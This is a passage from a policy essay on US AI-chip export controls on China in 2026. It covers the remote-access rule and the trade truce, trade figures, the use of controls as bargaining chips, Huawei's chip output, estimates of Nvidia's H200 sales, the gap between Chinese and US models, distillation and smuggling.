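Three months later, the Trump administration tightened the chip rules while tariffs were lower, the truce was in force, and Trump was about to visit China. This was the closest thing to a test of the chip controls by themselves.

The Board of Trade first met on 13 November, by video, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The Commerce Department released the remote-access rule on 16 November. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that the rule would affect China much more than blacklisting a single company would (AsiaOne).

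Trump made his "blowup" remark about the Megaspeed dispute the same day, as he left the White House for Asia. Megaspeed says it complies with the export rules, and officials may have argued over the evidence for that. Trump may also have been speaking loosely. But a Chinese official who heard the remark would have had good reason to think that American licensing decisions depend on more than what a chip can do.

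China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November. Two days later the rule took effect, and Xi met Trump in Shenzhen for about an hour. Xi had greeted Trump at the airport with a hug. Ng says it was the first time Xi had met a foreign leader at the airport since taking power. Trump called Xi "my friend".

The two presidents published little that they had actually agreed:

- On tariffs, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which carries the Chinese account, records only a call for more communication on trade. The first official statements gave no start date for the $30 billion of tariff cuts, according to China Money Network.
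- On farm goods, Trump told reporters that he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers". The Chinese account has him calling for more cooperation on farm products and energy, but it gives no new purchase and doesn't mention the old promises.
- On AI, Xi said the two countries should work together against security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump wanted cooperation on it too. Neither the truce nor the chip controls appears in the Chinese account.

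They did agree to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", a phrase their governments had already used in May.

China's later decision on mineral exports is a more useful sign. It had suspended its 2024 export ban for a year, and could have retaliated for the chip rule by letting that suspension lapse. Instead, on 24 November, it extended the suspension from 28 November to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese government institute, told Global Times that this showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". By early December, China also did not appear to have carried out its threat of countermeasures.

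A substantial new chip control didn't end the truce, at least for a few weeks. That counts against the claim that every restriction sets off retaliation, but China's restraint has several possible explanations. Its latest suspension of the ban on critical mineral exports lasts only two months, while the previous one lasted a year. Analysts quoted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) noted that the suspension ends at about the same time as the truce, which expires on 10 January. China can then reconsider both in the same month. Data centres over the new rule's limit also have until 17 February to get a licence, so Chinese companies may not have felt much of the effect yet.

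Xi may have been protecting his relationship with Trump, too. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told China Money Network that Trump was "Xi's best option", because Beijing blamed the new curbs on other people in his administration. If that is right, China held back partly because it thought Trump was less hostile than they were. It might have responded more harshly to the same rule from a president who openly called China an enemy.

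### What happened to ordinary trade

If chip controls were poisoning trade in general, that trade should have fallen after October 2022, and fallen again as the rules tightened. The US Census Bureau's figures for goods, in billions of dollars, look like this:

| Year | US exports to China | US imports from China | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 154 | 536 | 690 |
| 2023 | 148 | 427 | 575 |
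| 2024 | 143 | 439 | 582 |
| 2025 | 106 | 308 | 414 |

Trade between the United States and China fell by about 17 percent in 2023, but nearly all of the decline was in American imports from China, while the chip controls restrict exports to China. American retailers had overstocked during the pandemic and were ordering less from everyone. Companies were also moving assembly to Mexico and Vietnam, partly to avoid tariffs from Trump's first term. Some may have left China because they feared more conflict over technology, which these figures can't rule out.

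Total trade then rose slightly in 2024, the first full year after the United States extended its ban to the A800 and H800.

Goods trade between the United States and China fell by 29 percent in 2025, and tariffs are the obvious explanation. American imports from China fell by 30 percent and exports to China by 26 percent, as one would expect when both governments tax each other's goods. American farm exports to China fell by 65.7 percent to $8.4 billion, according to ARY News, which implies about $24.5 billion the year before. That $16 billion drop is more than two-fifths of the total fall in American goods exports to China. No chip rule covers soybeans or beef, and China had taxed both in direct response to American tariffs.

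The United States supplied 41 percent of China's soybeans in 2016 and about 20 percent in 2024. China began moving to other suppliers during the tariff war of 2018, four years before the first chip controls.

These totals are a poor measure of the damage that chip controls are most likely to do. They miss processors shipped from Taiwan, and the restricted metals are worth so little that losing all of them would barely change the imports column. The price of antimony and the closed Ford factory are better evidence of that damage, though tariffs seem to have caused the factory closure. Overall, tariffs explain far more of the decline in ordinary trade than chip controls do. Chip controls explain most of the mineral restrictions before 2025 and part of what happened after that.

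### Trading chips for soybeans

American officials say they restrict chips for security, but they have also used export controls as leverage in trade talks. In July 2025, when the Trump administration let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had used the H20 as a negotiating chip in Geneva and London. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the decision to the deal over rare-earth magnets. A few months later, the White House suspended the rule on subsidiaries as part of the agreement that restored soybean sales.

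Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticizes both the Biden and Trump administrations for treating advanced chips as a "geopolitical prize" to withhold or bargain with. This criticism seems harsh on Biden's officials, who repeatedly said that security measures weren't negotiable, whereas Trump's officials have said more than once that they are.

A willingness to bargain doesn't prove that the security reason is false. Governments trade away things that matter to their security all the time, and during the Cold War they did it with missiles. A sensible government should relax a control whenever

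value of what it gets > security it gives up

Trading away a control implies a limit on how much officials value it. Twenty-five million tonnes of soybeans cost roughly $10 billion. If officials gave up a control only to get that order, they either think the control provides less than $10 billion a year in security or have made a bad bargain. That valuation may be reasonable for a one-year delay to a rule about subsidiaries. It isn't compatible with Amodei's comparison of chip sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, which nobody would do for any amount of trade.

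What the United States gets in return also matters. Rare-earth magnets go into fighter jets and missiles, so an official who relaxes a chip rule to get them is exchanging one kind of military strength for another. Soybeans add almost nothing to American security, so trading chip access for magnets is much easier to defend on the government's own terms than trading it for soybean purchases. Trading it for inspections of Chinese data centres would be easier still to defend, because inspections would reduce the danger the chips create.

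The South Korean agreement makes it hard to tell which of these exchanges took place, because it combined minerals, soybeans, fentanyl, shipping and the subsidiaries rule in one package. A defender can say that Washington suspended its rule in return for the minerals and lowered tariffs in return for the soybeans. The timing supports that reading, since China's October controls and the American rule appeared within ten days of each other and were suspended together.

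But even a good bargain changes both governments' incentives. China learned in 2025 that it could get an American export control suspended by threatening the supply of rare earths, so it has a reason to keep that threat available. American officials have a reason to write new restrictions just to trade them away. Reuters noted in November that Trump had threatened or imposed technology restrictions before high-level meetings. If a chip rule appears three days before a summit, a Chinese negotiator can't easily tell whether it addresses a real danger or was written to be traded away.

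The Netherlands and Japan lose sales when they restrict exports of chipmaking machines, and they accept this partly because Washington tells them the danger is serious. Chatham House says American partners need a consistent position to follow. A Dutch minister might reasonably wonder why ASML should give up Chinese customers if the United States will relax its own controls to help its farmers.

One answer is for Washington to say in advance which controls it will negotiate over and which it won't. It has shown signs of doing this. The 2025 agreement made no promise to sell China frontier chips, and China Money Network reports that in Shenzhen Trump appeared to separate limits on the most sophisticated processors from sales of less advanced products. If that separation holds, the security case for refusing to sell the newest chips stays believable even while officials bargain over the H20.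 The separation would be more secure if it didn't depend on one president's views.

Bargaining over the controls is also evidence against the idea that they treat China as an enemy. A government that regarded China as hostile in all dealings wouldn't offer to relax them if China bought enough soybeans. The deals of 2025 most clearly show an administration that treats China as a difficult trading partner from which it still wants a great deal.

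The remote-access rule will probably be the next test. Xi and Trump expect to meet again in Miami in December, the truce runs out in January, and the data centres' deadline is in February. If the US drops the rule in exchange for farm purchases, it will be hard to keep arguing that the rule was needed to keep computing power from China's army.

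## Do the controls buy enough security to justify them?

The dual-use argument rests mainly on the premise that the controls keep computing power from China's army. That is true if China can't make chips as good as Nvidia's in similar numbers. If it can, refusing to sell it American chips offends China without making anyone safer. Huang says China already has enough computing power. The figures for 2026 suggest it has enough for some dangerous purposes and far too little for others.

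### What Huawei can make

Huawei's Ascend processors are China's leading AI chips. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) puts their output at 805,000 in 2025, well short of Chinese demand. Huang told Patel that Huawei had shipped "millions". Even if it has, the number of chips doesn't show how powerful each one is.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. High-bandwidth memory is the main limit, even though the estimate includes stockpiled foreign memory and some smuggled memory. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. As Chinese memory factories expand, Huawei's weaker processors should become the main limit, and Epoch AI expects them to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030.

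Huawei's own plans support this. Converge Digest lists a system for late 2026 that links 8,192 Ascend 950 chips to reach 8 exaFLOPS on 8-bit numbers. Each chip would be about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. The Ascend 960, originally due in late 2027, would roughly match the H100. In September 2026 Huawei moved one version of the 960 up to early 2027, but said the system using it would link only 4,096 chips instead of the planned 15,488, according to the Taiwanese outlet SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市 專家潑冷水* (2026). Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, admitted that the company could hardly meet demand even within China.

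Huang responds to such figures by saying that China has "plenty of logic", meaning processors, and so much electricity that it can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. He is right about the processors. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculated in 2025 that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) a year if they used all their advanced capacity for them. Huawei also builds its strategy around linking many chips, because it expects China to lag in manufacturing "for a relatively long time". But each die needs fast memory beside it, which China lacks. Huang also told Patel that China has empty data centres with the power on. He meant this as a sign of strength, but a shortage of chips could also explain why they are empty.

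Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the biggest American cloud companies did. Their share had been falling. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

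### What Chinese companies pay, and what Beijing turns away

Patel pointed out that DeepSeek's founder and the leaders of Alibaba's Qwen team have said they are limited by compute. Developers who want more chips might say this even if it weren't true, so prices are better evidence. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), roughly three times the price a year earlier, according to the Reuters story *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). The figure comes from one person and is an asking price, not a confirmed sale. Still, companies with plenty of good Chinese chips would have little reason to pay triple for a processor that Nvidia announced in 2023.

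Beijing has caused part of this shortage. The United States approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, and the first deliveries arrived in August. But James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance, which may be as large as 100,000 chips, has to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, while about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong because the Chinese government hadn't approved large imports. Officials had reportedly told companies that they could buy limited quantities for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should favour Chinese processors for running models.

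This fits neither side's account very well. If Beijing thought it had plenty of compute, it wouldn't need to ration chips by purpose, and if it thought H200s would decide the military balance in the next few years, it would hardly leave 600,000 of them in storage. Chinese leaders seem willing to accept slower progress in AI now so that Huawei has customers. While that lasts, an American ban on the H200 would deny China fewer chips than the ban's supporters expect. Beijing would also have little reason to resent the ban, since it is turning most of the chips away.

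### What $2.4 billion buys

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company didn't give the number of chips, but a price gives a rough count:

number of chips = revenue ÷ price per chip

The price is the uncertain part. A Chinese university paid 437,350 yuan each for two H200 cards in October, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). That is roughly $65,000, but it probably includes a dealer's margin, and large customers pay less. Assume that Nvidia received between $25,000 and $65,000 a chip, and that all the revenue came from H200s, each with a TPP of 15,830:

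| Assumed price | Chips | Total TPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $25,000 | 96,000 | 1.5 billion |
| $40,000 | 60,000 | 950 million |
| $65,000 | 37,000 | 580 million |

Sixty thousand H200s could in principle repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 in about two days.

Huawei produced an average of about 200,000 chips a quarter in 2025. Patel estimated that its Ascend 910C is equivalent to a third to a half of an H200. On peak arithmetic alone, the 910C has about four-fifths of an H200's performance, and the older 910B has roughly a third. Huawei's quarterly output was therefore equivalent to between 67,000 and 160,000 H200s, and the middle estimate of Nvidia's sales is 37 to 90 percent of that. Huawei has probably increased production since, which would lower the percentage. Even so, three months of Nvidia's licensed sales added a good deal to what Huawei, China's main supplier, could provide.

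Those sales made up only about 2 percent of the $115.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

The sales figure also seems too low for the stockpile in Hong Kong. At $25,000 each, 600,000 H200s would cost $15 billion, more than six times what Nvidia reported. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales in earlier quarters or not yet counted them, or Reuters' two sources may have been wrong about the number. If the sources were right, the stockpile equals roughly one to two years of Huawei's output at its 2025 rate.

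Chips that need no licence could add even more, because the rules limit the performance of each chip but not how many a company can buy. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules. If each card scores just below the 4,800 TPP limit, 3 million of them would match the peak arithmetic performance of about 900,000 H100s. However, they would be much harder to use together to train a large model, and the orders may not all be filled.

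The H200 decision also weakened the limit on quality. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the decision could reduce the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from a factor of 23.6 to 3.54.

### Three months behind, or seven

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to compare models that anyone can download with closed ones. On 3 December, the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI found a wider gap in hacking ability.

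Neither estimate directly measures China against the United States. American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so the full gap is probably longer. Chinese companies may be holding models back too.

A lead of three to seven months is long enough to help defenders. Between April and December 2026, the best models went from sometimes breaking into the UK AI Security Institute's easier test network to breaking into the harder one every time. A country half a year behind would have been between those two points, and the companies and agencies with early access to the stronger models could have used those months to repair their software.

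The same lead is too short for most military purposes. An air force can't design and build a new aircraft in seven months, and a secret advantage in AI would matter in a war over Taiwan only if the war began before China caught up. Three months also leaves little room for the slowdown that Amodei hopes a lead would allow, because a pause of that length would use up the whole lead unless China paused too. With a gap this short, nobody has won the race yet. Senator Tim Scott said in his opening statement at Huang's hearing that it would have a winner whether one called China a "competitor, adversary, or whatever term you prefer", according to Hendrix.

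The gap is also much smaller than China's shortage of chips would suggest. If a model's quality depended only on the compute used to train it, then roughly:

lag = doubling time × log₂(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute)

A country with a tenth of the leader's compute, the figure Patel cited, is 3.3 doublings behind. At six to ten months per doubling, the pace Del Sozzo and colleagues report, its models would trail by 20 to 33 months. The calculation is crude, since a country can concentrate its chips on a few training runs while American companies use many of theirs to serve customers. But that alone doesn't explain such a large difference between the estimated lag and the actual one.

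### Why the gap is so short

One explanation is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This can take far less computing than developing the same abilities from scratch. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of distillation on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

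Distillation isn't in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service. Chip controls can't do much to stop it, because it depends more on access to an American model than on American chips. It works best for catching up, since a company can't copy answers that no model yet gives. If distillation explains most of the short gap, American companies could lengthen their lead by checking their customers more carefully, without any new export rule.

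Smuggling is a failure of the controls themselves. Huang acknowledged it for the first time at the Senate hearing on 3 December, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He denied having lied earlier when he said Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspections gave it the impression that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes", Mollman reports. Huang said Nvidia still had no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips. The Justice Department is also investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

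Nobody knows how many chips get through. AI Frontiers cites estimates for 2024 that range from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands, and even the low end would be enough to supply the small quantities that Chinese military units have asked for. Huang told the senators that Nvidia now has software called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips. His admission also weakens his argument to Patel, because few people would risk prison to smuggle Nvidia's chips if Huawei's were a full replacement.

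ByteDance and Alibaba also rent large numbers of American chips in Southeast Asia, according to AI Frontiers. Epoch AI's 5 percent figure counts only what Chinese companies own, so it understates what they can use. The remote-access rule came too late to affect the models in Raschka's comparison.

Better algorithms are the remaining explanation, and Chatham House considers them the most important one in the long run. It attributes DeepSeek's low costs to better memory management and AI-generated training data, and concludes that laboratories find ways to work around hardware shortages. Huang made the same point to Patel, saying that chips improve by about 25 percent a year while good computer science can bring a tenfold gain.

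More efficient methods let a country do more with the same chips. But DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, and American companies can use them on ten times the hardware. If both sides become ten times as efficient, the ratio between them doesn't change. Efficiency closes the gap only when the follower improves faster or keeps its methods secret. However, it also lowers the compute needed for any given dangerous ability, so a fixed stock of Chinese chips becomes more dangerous every year even if the United States stays just as far ahead.

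The controls may have encouraged Chinese work on open and efficient models. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted how often programmers copied public language-model projects to adapt them. Copying rose around major American policy announcements, by 0.143 copies per project per week for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted towards compressing models and running them efficiently. The paper presents these as associations. Chinese interest in open models was already growing quickly, and any company with expensive chips wants to use fewer of them.

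These explanations support different conclusions about the controls. Smuggling and rented chips are reasons to enforce the controls better or extend them. Distillation and better algorithms suggest that even perfect enforcement wouldn't produce a long lead in model quality. None of these gives China enough chips to run millions of copies of a model, where the shortage should matter most. A three-month gap can't show that the controls failed, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be today if their developers had been free to buy as many Nvidia chips as they wanted since 2022.

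### Did the controls build China's chip industry?

Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, said at a company event in 2025 that export controls had forced Huawei to build a domestic supply chain or risk becoming obsolete, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) links the controls to faster Chinese chip production, though it claims only a correlation.

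Huawei expects about $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, 2026). Its buyers include Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that the two companies are set to dominate sales of chips for AI servers in China as Nvidia retreats. Analysts cited in *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (Tom's Hardware) expect Chinese chips to take nearly all of the Chinese market.

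But a large market share doesn't mean a large supply. Chinese chips could reach 90 percent simply because few foreign ones get in. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in its latest quarter, so it earns Huawei's expected revenue for the whole year in about ten days.

Supporters of the controls reply that China was already pursuing self-reliance. Jin and colleagues note that the government named it a national priority in its 13th and 14th Five-Year Plans, the first of which began in 2016, six years before the chip controls. Beijing's reluctance to let in H200s that Washington has approved is further evidence, since the government is choosing Chinese chips when it could have American ones. But Chinese officials might have worried less about depending on Nvidia if the United States hadn't already cut off supplies several times.

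After eight years of official encouragement to buy domestic chips, Chinese companies still overwhelmingly preferred Nvidia. Of 103 models that Chinese developers released in 2024, 100 used American hardware for training, according to AI Frontiers. The controls, and later Beijing's import limits, gave Huawei customers that the Five-Year Plans hadn't. So although the controls didn't start the Chinese chip industry, they probably did speed it up.

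The ban on chips increases demand for Huawei's products, and the added customers bring it money and engineering experience. But other American and allied controls deny Huawei memory and chipmaking machines, which limits how many chips it can make. So Huawei can have record sales and still be unable to supply all the chips Chinese companies want.

The United States may therefore be gaining security now in exchange for less influence later. Suppose the controls lead China to become self-sufficient in AI chips in 2032 instead of 2034. The United States would restrict China's computing power until 2032, then lose two years of influence. That is a good exchange if the next few years are the most dangerous ones, as Amodei believes, but a poor one if the danger grows steadily. When Patel spoke of "these few critical years", Huang asked which years he meant. Patel said the next few, because models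 would soon be able to carry out cyberattacks. The tests of December 2026 suggest that he was right about what models would be able to do.
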